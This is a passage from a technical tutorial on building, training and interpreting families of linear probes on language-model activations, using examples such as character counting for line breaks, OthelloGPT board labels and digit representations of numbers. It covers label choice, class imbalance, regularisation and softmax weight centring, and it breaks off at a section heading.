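# Training one linear probe per value of a quantity: how to build a probe family, read it, and avoid being misled

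## What a family of probes is and why one probe is not enough

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the input. A probe family is a set of linear probes trained on the same activations, one for each value of a quantity. Probe families help show how a network stores an ordered quantity, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed case, in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other groups have since looked for the same structure in models whose weights anyone can download.

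### Basic concepts

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer code. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and send it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A head's QK weights determine how much attention each earlier position gets, and its OV weights determine what the head adds to the residual stream.

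A regression probe predicts a number from an activation x as w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant called the bias. A classifier probe for the value k computes a response of the same form, w_k·x + b_k. The softmax function turns the responses of all the probes into probabilities that add up to one. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, and warns that good probe performance is easier to obtain than to interpret.

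Three further tools describe how activations are arranged in space. The class mean for a count of 42 is the average activation over all tokens at which the count is 42. Averaging cancels out differences in topic, grammar and other features, as long as they do not vary with the count. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If a few components capture nearly all the variation, a plot in those few dimensions loses little information. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Bassi and Tomar (2026) caution in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* that class means can lie on a tidy curve while the individual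 tokens scatter widely around it.

### Counting characters without seeing the page

Source code, email archives and scanned court rulings often have line breaks at a fixed width. A model that predicts the next token of such text must also predict where the lines end. People do this by eye, but the model receives only integer token IDs, with no information about each token's length in characters. It has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

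Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with two prompts in text wrapped at 50 characters. The first ends with the line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break. In the second prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the correct prediction is "tin". The character count is 42 in both prompts, so the predictions differ because of the length of the next word.

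Neither prompt states the limit of 50. One earlier line has 49 characters, and the next line begins with "the", so the limit must be at least 49 and at most 52, since "the" would have fit at 53. At 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit too, so a reader needs more lines to determine the limit. Haiku predicts the breaks with high probability by the third line, for every width the team tried from 15 to 150. Miscounting by a few characters is enough to spoil the prediction.

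### A straight ruler on a bent line

The obvious first test is a single regression. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one to Haiku's residual stream after layer 1, with the character count as its target, and obtained an R² of 0.985. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Even with a score of 0.985, the paper explicitly avoids concluding that Haiku has a "count direction", a straight line along which the activation moves as the text line grows.

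A linear readout can get a nearly perfect R² even when the points lie on a strongly bent curve. Suppose we space 150 dots evenly along a half circle, number them in order, and project each one straight down onto the diameter. The projected positions stay in order, and the R² between position and number is 0.985. (With more and more dots, it approaches 96/π⁴, about 0.986.) This equals Haiku's score only by coincidence, because Haiku's curve is not a half circle.

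Neighbouring dots are equally far apart on the half circle, but the ruler loses this even spacing, and the gap between them is about 95 times as large in the middle as at either end. The loss barely lowers R², because R² measures errors relative to the whole range from 1 to 150. On counts spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.985 still means a typical error of about five characters, which is the difference between "tin" at 46 and "aluminum" at 51.

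How well a single linear probe can read the count depends on the shape of the curve that the representations follow. On a full circle, where the last point returns to the first, the best linear fit reaches an R² of only 0.61. On a helix that climbs at a steady rate, a probe along the axis reads every count perfectly, however wide the coils are. A high R² therefore shows that the representation has a component that rises with the count, but not how much of the representation lies in other directions.

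In Haiku, a single direction misses much of the variation between counts. Gurnee and colleagues computed the class means after layer 2 for all 150 counts and ran PCA on them. If the means lay on a straight line, one component would capture all of their variance, but it took six to reach 95%. In the first three components, the means trace a curve that resembles a helix.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found something close to the textbook helix in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Their best regression, at layer 5, reached an R² of 0.86. Three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the class means. Two rotate as the count grows, and the third climbs almost steadily. For the same model and layer, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports 0.791 and 97.1%. Todd and colleagues fitted their regression only to counts from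 20 up, which may explain part of the gap in R². T-Tech's paper covers seven open models, and in most of the stronger ones the means also follow a smooth, ordered path. GPT-2, an older model, has a less coherent path, and its best R² is 0.363.

The pattern extends beyond line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with several random strings of equal length, so that the model could predict where the next string would end. The model's representations of the current position and the target length each lie on a curve, and the two curves line up where the position equals the target length.

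Readable quantities do not always form a curve, though. Bassi and Tomar studied four ordered quantities in three open models. For the column index in a table, a single component captured over 90% of the variance of the class means from the middle layers on. For the size of a number, labelled by its power of ten, the class means needed four or five components and showed no clear order along them. Regressions for number size still reached an R² above 0.93 on the training data and between 0.54 and 0.69 on new data. The drop shows that part of the training score came from memorisation, but the regressions also recovered some information that carried over to new data.

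Writing with vision models in mind, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed even when the representation is not linear. They fed pairs of numbers through two simulated networks, one trained to make the pair easy to read and one left with random weights. With 1,024 units in the final layer, a linear probe recovered the pair almost perfectly from both, although the activations formed a flat plane in the trained network and a saddle in the random one. A linear prediction in the other direction, from the pair to the activations, distinguished the two networks, with an R² of 0.99 for the trained one and roughly 0.2 for the random one. The paper notes that a quantity stored faithfully along a curve also scores low on this backward test, so a low score can reveal that a representation is not linear but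 cannot identify its shape.

### Why a model would bend the line

Gurnee and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is resolution. On a straight ray, neighboring counts must be a minimum distance apart to be distinguishable despite noise, and at that spacing the vector for 150 is much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle such differences badly, partly because they rescale activations between layers, which discards much of the difference in length. A curve through several dimensions can keep the counts far enough apart while all the vectors stay similar in length.

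The second reason a curve is useful is that it lets an attention head compare the count i with the width k. A head matches two vectors by their dot product. If i and k were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with i instead of peaking near the end of the line. The dot product of two points on a circle depends on the angle between them and is largest when they coincide. A head can therefore rotate one curve relative to the other so that the match is best when the line is almost full. Both arguments came after the discovery of the curve and explain why it would be useful, but the evidence that Haiku has one comes from the measurements.

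### Four views of the same object

Instead of the single regression, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count from 1 to 150. They compared this family with three other descriptions of the same representation. One of these uses sparse features, which are directions that a dictionary-learning method finds without labels. Each feature is active on few inputs.

| View | What it is in Haiku | How to read the count from it | What it is good for |
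|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | Ten features, each active over its own range of counts | Which features are active, and how strongly | Getting oriented |
| Subspace | The six dimensions with most of the variation in the class means | Activations that lie close together have similar counts | Interventions on the model |
| Curve | A one-dimensional path inside that subspace | The nearest point on the path; the length of the projected vector gives the confidence | Following how the model builds the count and uses it to detect the edge |
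| Probe family | 150 logistic probes | The softmax of the 150 responses | Analysing the QK and OV weights of attention heads |

The four pieces of evidence are not equally independent. The subspace and the curve both come from the class means, and the probes use the same labels, so these three agree partly because they share inputs. The sparse features come from a method that was never given character counts. Typically two of them are active at once, one weakening as the next strengthens, and the ten together closely reproduce the curve of class means, with slight kinks near the feature directions. This match supports the curve better than a fourth analysis of the same labels would have. The team also found the features first, after making little progress with one-dimensional regression probes.

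### What a family adds to a single probe

A regression gives one direction and one score, while a family of 150 probes gives 150 directions and, for every pair of counts, the average response of one count's probe to tokens with the other count. The main benefit is being able to see these directions and responses, rather than greater accuracy, since Haiku's 150 probes still have a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

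Suppose that the class means did lie on a straight line, in order. The mean for count v would then be a + t_v·d, where a is a starting point, d the direction of the line, and t_v a number that rises with v. The average response of the probe for 75 would be

w_75·a + b_75 + t_v·(w_75·d)

and as v grows this can only rise throughout, only fall throughout, or stay flat. If the probe's average response instead climbs to a peak near 75 and drops on both sides, the means cannot lie on such a line. The breadth of the peak is informative too. Where the probe for 75 responds almost as strongly at 70 and 80, the activations barely separate those counts, and a researcher can check whether this blur is the same at 20 as at 140. The overlap between neighbours also appears in the weight vectors, through their cosine similarities. In Haiku the responses even rise again at distant counts, an effect known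 as ringing.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trained one probe for each of nine means of a bell-shaped distribution, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Each probe transferred only to nearby means and did worse on more distant ones, so no single direction could work for the whole range.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, shows what a regression on the value alone can miss. For songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b, the function of release date that a linear probe reads best is very nearly the year itself, so an ordinary regression finds it. Modell's method also searches for other functions of the date that a linear probe can read, and it found several that pick out individual decades between the 1950s and the 2010s. Their R² on new titles was modest, between 0.34 and 0.44. The method fits smooth functions and doesn't require dividing the quantity into separate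 values. A probe family does require this, along with enough examples of every value, but each of its probes is easy to interpret as the detector for a single value, such as 42.

Work with a probe family goes through the following steps, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the quantity and its range, and label every token with its value.
2. Train one probe per value on the same activations.
3. Average each probe's response at each true value, and examine the peaks, their widths and any ringing.
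4. Compare the weight vectors with the class means, because the direction that best reads out a value may differ from the direction in which the model stores it.
5. Project the outputs and weights of attention heads onto the probe directions to find the parts that write the quantity.
6. Rule out easier explanations for the probes' success, such as memorised tokens.
7. Alter the activations and check whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

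## Choosing the quantity, its labels and the range of values

A probe family can reveal only the quantity in its labels, and the model may represent a slightly different one. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem early in their project, when they tried to understand line breaking using only probes and interventions. They later concluded that they had trained probes for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a fusion of the current position and the line width. They also looked in the wrong places, because they did not expect Haiku to represent the width only at the line-break tokens. In addition, they used one-dimensional regressions, which do not suit a curved representation.

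The team used sparse features to work out what to label. At first, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the team could not easily tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The team then wrapped ordinary prose at known widths and averaged each feature's activation at each character count. The ten count features stood out because each had a smooth peak, which suggested that Haiku tracks the count as a quantity in its own right. T-Tech used the same procedure on open models with published feature dictionaries and found features whose peaks spanned almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often missed this link to position. A researcher who has a feature dictionary can therefore compare several candidate labels with little effort before training any probes.

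Even a well-chosen quantity needs an exact definition. Gurnee and colleagues count all characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. The label for "called" in the aluminum prompt is therefore 42, but it would be 35 if the count stopped before the current token. The two definitions differ by the length of the current token, which varies, so a probe's bias cannot correct for the difference.

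### My disc or a black disc

The best-known case of a wrong label comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and a move can flip the opponent's discs. A team trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the list of previous moves. Non-linear probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, but linear probes could not, so the team concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly.

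In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6% by changing the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. A non-linear probe reached 98.7% with the original labels.

The colour labels failed because OthelloGPT stores each disc's colour relative to the player about to move. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. OthelloGPT stores the product s·c along a direction. Black and white discs both lie at +1 on half of the moves and at −1 on the other half, so their averages coincide and no linear probe can separate them along this direction. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining s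 with s·c.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how the mistake was discovered. On odd moves, one neuron responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, and on even moves it responded to the reverse. Linear colour probes trained only on odd moves, or only on even moves, were nearly perfect. They also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once Nanda flipped their output.

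The same check works for other quantities. If probes succeed within each part of the data but fail on the full dataset, the label probably needs to include the variable that separates the parts. For line breaking, line width is an obvious variable to split by.

### Whole numbers or digits

Language models' arithmetic errors suggest that they represent numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point out that when models add 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, they are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it wasn't the last one. A model that stored only the size of a number would mostly miss by small amounts.

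Levy and Geva therefore labelled each number by its digits. They fed the numbers up to 2,000 to two open models and trained probes on 1,800 of them. For a digit t in base b, the target was a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

The angle of the probe's output gives the digit. On the 200 remaining numbers, the base-10 probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases, and below 1% when the researchers placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 points.

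A probe family needs only ten members if the labels are digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with one output per digit accurately read a model's answers to three-digit arithmetic from the deeper layers, while a single linear regression did poorly.

Later work makes it doubtful that the whole number was the wrong label. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered whole values from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in most of the models they tried, using embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Failure on a circle of 2,000 points is also weak evidence against other ways of reading the number, because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for neighbouring digits.

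Each model has one embedding for the number 42, so an ordinary probe for 42 would have only one training example and none left for testing. Kadlčík and colleagues instead built the weight vectors for all 1,000 values from one fixed set of sine and cosine waves, so training on other numbers also determines the weight vector for 42. The method did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of this wave pattern.

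A probe can fail because the label is wrong, or because the label is right but the probe has the wrong form. It helps to vary the label and the form one at a time, as Nanda and colleagues did when they kept the probe linear and changed only the labels.

The choice of training text also affects where the probes work. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the wave-based probes to the inner layers and tested them on numbers left out of training. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on numbers in natural sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the arithmetic prompts failed on natural sentences. Rewrapping real prose, as Gurnee and colleagues did, gives exact labels and keeps the natural wording.

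### How far the values should run

Researchers have chosen quite different ranges. They generally do not explain the limits, so the reasons in this table are inferences from the set-ups.

| Quantity | Values | Study | Likely reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last break | 1 to 150 | Gurnee and colleagues | The widest lines have 150 characters |
| Characters remaining in the line | 0 to 39 | Gurnee and colleagues | The next word can only be too long near the end of the line |
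| Characters in a token | 1 to 14 | Gurnee and colleagues | Longer tokens are rare |
| Mean of a bell-shaped distribution | 300 to 700, in steps of 50 | *The Shape of Beliefs* | Nearly all the numbers drawn stay between 0 and 999 |
| Depth of nested brackets | 0 to 10 | Bassi and Tomar | Deeper nesting is rare |

*The Shape of Beliefs* used a standard deviation of 100 and moved any number outside 0 to 999 to the nearest end of that range. Limiting the mean to between 300 and 700 makes this rare, because even at those limits the nearest end is about three standard deviations away. With a mean of 900, about 16% of the numbers would be moved to 999, so the prompt would no longer show a bell shape and its average would fall below the label.

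The range also affects how good a regression looks. For whole numbers spread evenly from 1 to n, the variance of the labels is (n² − 1)/12, so a narrower range makes the same error weigh more. Suppose that a probe has a typical error of 5 characters, as Haiku's do:

| Range | Variance of the labels | R² with an error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 150 | about 1,875 | 1 − 25/1,875 = 0.987 |
| 1 to 40 | about 133 | 1 − 25/133 = 0.81 |
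| 1 to 14 | about 16 | 1 − 25/16 = −0.5 |

The probe's error is 5 in all three rows, which is excellent on a scale of 150 but worse than always guessing the average on a scale of 14. In practice the error would probably change with the range, because Haiku's count features become broader at higher counts. A probe restricted to the first 40 characters would probably err by less than 5 and score above 0.81.

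Comparing errors in characters is therefore safer than comparing values of R², especially between studies. The best R² in T-Tech's study, for Gemma-2-9B, was 0.868 on counts from 0 to 149. If the counts were evenly spread, that corresponds to an error of nearly 16 characters, about three times Haiku's.

### Line width as a hidden variable

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped their text at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. A count of 10 occurs at every width, a count of 42 at 22 of them, and a count of 148 only at a width of 150. If a researcher pools all the widths, low counts are more common than high ones, and a high count also implies a wide line.

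The team does not report how it combined the widths, so any estimate of the imbalance depends on an assumption. If each width contributes the same number of lines, a count of 10 is about 28 times as common as a count of 148. If the same text appears once at every width, the narrow versions have more lines, and the ratio rises to about 75. Both figures are somewhat too low, because many lines in the widest version break before reaching 148 characters.

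Unequal classes shift the biases of the probes. In a well-fitted softmax classifier, the response for the value k is

log p(x | k) + log π_k + c

Here p(x | k) measures how typical the activation x is of tokens with the value k, π_k is the share of training tokens with that value, and c is the same for every value. The term log π_k depends only on how the researcher assembled the data. If 10 is 28 times as common as 148 in the training data, this term lowers the response of the probe for 148 by log 28, or about 3.3, relative to the probe for 10. If 10 is 75 times as common, the shift is 4.3. Someone comparing the two probes could easily mistake this shift for a weaker representation of high counts.

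The shift hardly matters for telling 10 from 148, since their activations are so different, but it can matter between neighbouring counts. A count of 145 occurs at two widths and 146 at only one, so the probe for 145 has an advantage of log 2, or about 0.7, on any token that could be either.

Uneven sampling should affect the weight vectors less than the biases. For two classes, Yu (2024) notes that if the logistic model is correct, the slopes (a probe's weights) can still be estimated consistently, but the intercept (its bias) cannot be identified. SAS, which makes statistical software, describes correcting for uneven sampling by adding a fixed offset to the model or by weighting the examples. Weighting seems to work better when the model is not quite right. It is the safer choice for probes, since no one knows that a logistic model describes activations exactly. If there is plenty of text,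 drawing the same number of tokens for each count is simpler than either correction.

However, balancing the counts does not separate them from line width. Every token with a count of 148 comes from a line of width 150, so the probe for 148 can succeed partly by detecting wide lines. Gurnee and colleagues found signals of this kind in Haiku. Among its features for counts of roughly 20 to 45, one was active at all widths, one was more active on wide lines, and one was more active on tokens near the end of the line.

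One remedy is to fix the line width. T-Tech wrapped all its text at 150 characters, which makes the counts almost equally common and stops width from varying with them. But the count and the characters remaining then always add up to 150, so a probe for a count of 42 is also a probe for 108 characters remaining, and you can't tell from this data which of the two the model stores.

A fixed width can also make the shape of the curve hard to interpret. In the three stronger models for which T-Tech measured the rotation of the class means, one full turn took about 155 characters, close to the line width. We can't tell from a single width whether the turn would shrink in narrower text. Repeating the measurement at a width of 100 would help settle this.

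A compromise is to use several widths but only the counts that occur in all of them. For example, the 15 widths from 80 to 150 all contain every count from 1 to 75. Sampling each combination of count and width equally often removes both the imbalance between counts and the link between count and width, but halves the range. Gurnee and colleagues' limit on characters remaining leaves the classes nearly balanced from the start, because every value from 0 to 39 occurs at between 23 and 28 of the widths.

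Whatever widths the training data covers, researchers should also test the probes on widths outside it. For example, they could train the probes on lines of 100 characters or more and test them on narrower lines, then plot the predicted count minus the true count for each width. If the probes rely only on the count, the errors should centre on zero at every width. If they also rely on the width, the errors will drift up or down as the lines get narrower.

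### Tokens outside the range

A probe family cannot show that a value is missing from its list. Its softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a family for 0 to 39 characters remaining must assign a token with 60 remaining to one of those values. That value need not be 39, the nearest one, because nothing in the training data determines how the probes respond at 60. If the curve of activations bends back on itself, the activation at 60 may look more like that of a much smaller value.

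The probes can give a high probability to one of the listed values even when the true value is not on the list. If one response exceeds each of the other 39 by 6, its probability is 91%. In a line of 150 characters, nearly three quarters of the positions have 40 or more characters remaining, so tokens outside the range are common. Researchers must leave these tokens out when they measure the output of attention heads over characters remaining. For work on unfiltered text, they can train one more probe for "40 or more".

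### Bin width and the ends of the range

Researchers can group neighboring values and train one probe per group. Grouping counts into bins of five would reduce 150 probes to 30 and give each one about five times as many examples. Replacing each count with the middle of its bin adds a squared error of (5² − 1)/12 = 2, which raises a typical error of 5 characters to only about 5.2. With bins of 20, the error would be about 7.6. Narrow bins are still useful for studying the shape of the curve, and they are easy to merge afterwards.

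Noise in the prompt can also limit how fine the bins should be. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Llama 3.2 needed about 100 numbers before its predictions matched the distribution. The average of 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100 has a standard error of 10. Means 50 apart are then easy to distinguish, but even an ideal estimator could not reliably distinguish means 10 apart.

*The Shape of Beliefs* also shows a way to check whether a grid is fine enough. It estimates the weight vector for 350 from the trained vectors for nearby values, then compares the estimate with the vector trained for 350. A close match suggests that the curve has no sharp turns between grid points. Smaller steps would be worth using if the match is poor.

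Bins can also group the wrong values together. Bassi and Tomar binned numbers by powers of ten, which put 1,000 and 9,999 in the same class but 999 and 1,000 in different ones. This may partly explain why their class means for number size showed no clear order, since models also represent individual digits, but they did not try another labelling.

The ends of the range often have few examples, so they need separate attention. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes for line width, although their data had only 28 nominal widths. If those were the labels, 122 of the probes would have no examples. The label is presumably the actual length of each line, which varies because a line breaks after the last word that fits. A table of examples per value, made before training, would show which values have few or none.

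The values at the ends of the range can also differ in kind from the rest. For bracket depth, Bassi and Tomar found that a single component captured over 90% of the variance of the class means. That component may partly reflect the order of the depths, but much of it may only separate text outside brackets from text inside them. In Gemma-2-2B, the class means for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 has a different one. Repeating the analysis without depth 0 would show how much order remains.

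In Llama 3 1B, Kadlčík and colleagues failed to read the embeddings of only four numbers correctly, and these were 0, 4, 977 and 999, all at or near the ends of the range. The probe for the highest value also has neighbours on only one side, so training does not prevent it from responding to higher values. To study counts up to 150, a researcher can wrap some text at 170 characters, train probes for the additional counts, and leave those probes out of the analysis. The lower end cannot be extended this way because no count comes before 1.

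## Training one probe per value

Researchers usually train a probe family by fitting a single classifier that chooses among all the values at once. Gurnee and colleagues refer to 150 logistic probes, but note in a footnote that they trained them jointly, as one 150-way classification problem. *The Shape of Beliefs* likewise uses one classifier for its nine means. Training 150 independent yes-or-no probes can give different results, although "a separate probe for each value" describes both procedures.

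### Fitting the family

The work begins with running the labelled text through the model and saving the activation at every token after one layer. All the probes must use the same layer, since later steps compare their weight vectors. The joint classifier gives the value k the probability

p(k | x) = exp(w_k·x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·x + b_j)

where the sum runs over all the values j. Training looks for the weights and biases that minimise

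−(average of log p(true value | x)) + λ·Σ_k |w_k|²

The first term is small when the probes give the correct values a high probability. The second term is an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength.

The probes influence one another during training. Leaving the penalty aside, a token with activation x and a true count of 42 changes each weight vector by a step proportional to

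(1 − p(42 | x))·x for k = 42, and −p(k | x)·x for every other k

Suppose the probes currently give 43 a probability of 30% and 120 a probability near zero. Training on the token then changes w_43 a lot and w_120 hardly at all. Training therefore mainly adjusts each probe to separate its value from the values most often confused with it.

The training objective contains no information about the order of the values. Renumbering the classes at random would change the names of the probes but not the best fit. So if neighbouring counts have similar weight vectors, the similarity must come from the activations. A regression on the count would build in the order.

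### Splitting the text and choosing the penalty

A probe family has many parameters. Each activation in Llama 3.2 1B, the main model in *The Shape of Beliefs*, has 2,048 numbers, so a family for 150 values would have 307,200 weights and 150 biases. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) note in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* that a linear readout can match any labels if there are no more points than dimensions and the points are linearly independent. With 2,000 tokens from this Llama model, a regression could fit the character counts perfectly, but it could also fit random numbers perfectly. Only the score on new tokens is informative, and even that needs a comparison, such as the score of probes trained on arbitrary labels (a control task).

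The new tokens should come from new documents. Tokens in one document share names, topics and formatting, and adjacent tokens have similar counts. If a researcher splits the tokens at random, a probe can score well partly by using features specific to the passage. When the same passage appears at several line widths, all its versions should go on the same side of the split. *The Shape of Beliefs* used 80% of its data for training and 20% for testing, but it does not report whether it kept each number sequence on one side of the split, which matters because every position in a sequence has the same label.

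Choosing λ requires a set of documents separate from the training and test sets. *Regularization Paths for GLMs via Coordinate Descent*, which describes a widely used program for fitting logistic models, recommends trying many values of λ and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. Researchers with little data can use cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the held-out set. The paper sometimes uses deviance (minus twice the log-likelihood) to measure fit, because deviance varies more smoothly with λ than the error rate does. It also often uses the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. Dropping the penalty is risky because, if the training data can be perfectly separated, the weights grow without limit as the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

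*To tune or not to tune*, a study of penalised logistic regression, advises leaving the bias out of the penalty and rescaling the inputs to a common variance, because the effect of an L2 penalty depends on the scale of the inputs. Weights fitted to rescaled inputs are not in the model's own coordinates, so a researcher must divide each weight by the standard deviation of its input before comparing the weights with the output of an attention head. It is also worth refitting the family with penalties ten times weaker and ten times stronger, because the penalty strength λ affects the directions of the weight vectors as well as their lengths.

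### Five values on a straight line

Suppose that a model stores a value in the simplest possible way, as a single number x that equals the value k. Give the probe for k the weight k and the bias −k²/2. Its response is then

kx − k²/2 = x²/2 − (x − k)²/2

The term x²/2 is the same for every probe, so the probe for the integer nearest to x always has the highest response. At x = 3, the probes for 2, 3 and 4 respond with 4, 4.5 and 4. The same formula works for 150 values or any other number of values.

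Ordinary training produces probes of this kind. *Classification 1* (Tibshirani, 2013) gives the formula for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that assumes every class has the same normal spread around its own mean. For equally common classes with means of 1, 2, 3 and so on and a standard deviation of 1, the score for class k at input x reduces to kx − k²/2. A softmax classifier trained on plenty of such data would learn the same probabilities.

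If the only values are 1 to 5, these probes give the correct value a probability of 40% at x = 3, and give 2 and 4 a probability of 24% each. Multiplying all the weights and biases by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the probability of the correct value to 99%. A single dimension is therefore enough for correct and confident predictions if there is little noise.

One-against-the-rest training fits each probe separately to distinguish its value from all the others. If the values lie on a straight line, a probe's output cannot be high at 3 and low at both 2 and 4. If the values 1 to 5 are also equally common, the best probe for 3 outputs 20% for every value, and the best probe for 4 gives a higher output at 5 (44%) than at 4 (28%).

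A third method, least squares on indicator labels, trains each probe to output 1 for its own value and 0 for the rest. For n equally common values with an average of m, the output of the probe for k is

(1/n)·[1 + 12(k − m)(x − m)/(n² − 1)]

The probe for the highest value has the largest output whenever x is above the average, and the probe for the lowest value does whenever x is below it. With 150 counts on a straight line, this family would predict only 1 or 150. A regression on the count would make no errors on the same data.

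The table shows the three methods' outputs for the values 1 to 5 when the true value is 4. The one-against-the-rest probes have no penalty, so the probes for 1 and 5 perfectly separate their values from the rest.

| Method | Probe for 1 | Probe for 2 | Probe for 3 | Probe for 4 | Probe for 5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (response) | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 4 |
| One against the rest (probability) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 | 4 |
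| Least squares (output) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 |

Textbooks call this failure of least squares "masking". *Linear Methods for Classification*, a chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, illustrates it with three groups of points that straight boundaries separate perfectly. Least squares never predicts the middle group. Adding the square of x as an input fixes this for three groups in a row, but according to the chapter, K groups may require powers up to K − 1. Tibshirani says masking is not uncommon with a moderate number of classes and few input dimensions. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but masking still occurs if the class means lie on a line, because the other dimensions then contain no information about the value.

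One-against-the-rest probes do better together than their individual outputs suggest. In the table, when the value is 4, the probe for 4 gives the highest probability, even though it would respond more strongly to a 5. Picking the highest probability also recovers the other four values. The scikit-learn example *Decision Boundaries of Multinomial and One-vs-Rest Logistic Regression* compares softmax and one-against-the-rest classifiers on three overlapping groups roughly in a row. Softmax labelled 99.5% of the points correctly and one-against-the-rest 97.6%, both on the data used for fitting. Their boundaries differed most for the middle group. *The Shape of Beliefs* also tried both methods and chose softmax because the one-against-the-rest probes were worse at separating one mean from all the others.

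### Centring the weights

The weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 also solve the straight-line example. They are the weights 1 to 5 with 3 subtracted from each, which lowers every response by 3x. The differences between the probes' responses stay the same, so the probabilities do too. More generally, adding the same vector to every weight vector and the same number to every bias never changes a softmax prediction.

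The subtraction does change the quantities that researchers examine in a probe family. With the original weights, the probes for 2 and 4 point in the same direction (cosine similarity 1), but after the subtraction they point in opposite directions (cosine similarity −1). The response of the probe for 3 originally rises with x, but after the subtraction it is constant and cannot detect anything by itself. It is the highest response at x = 3 only because the other four are lower there. A probe from a jointly trained family therefore may not work as a detector on its own.

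An L2 penalty removes this ambiguity. Among the equivalent versions, it favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, in which the weight vectors sum to zero. *Regularization Paths for GLMs via Coordinate Descent* proves this, and shows that an L1 penalty, which uses absolute values instead of squares, leads to a version centred on the median. Some models instead subtract the last class's weights from those of every class, as *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes. The last probe then has a weight vector of zero, so its cosine similarity with the others is undefined.

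The optimiser also affects whether the weight vectors stay centred. The steps that one token causes across all the probes add up to zero, so without a penalty, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the weight vectors. They stay centred if they all start at zero, but if they start at random values, their random sum persists until the penalty shrinks it, which may take longer than the training run. Optimisers such as Adam do not preserve the sum, because they rescale the step for each weight separately.

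The easy solution is to subtract the average weight vector from each probe's weights after training, and the average bias from each probe's bias. This works only for softmax probes, because each one-against-the-rest probe produces its own probability, and subtracting a shared vector would change its predictions.

Even centred cosines depend on the range of values in the family. With the values 1 to 5, the centred weights for 2 and 4 are −1 and 1, so their probes point in opposite directions. With the values 1 to 9, the weights are −3 and −1, so the probes point in the same direction. A negative similarity between two values therefore means they lie on opposite sides of the family's average, which shifts when a researcher adds or drops values.

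### Telling a line from a curve

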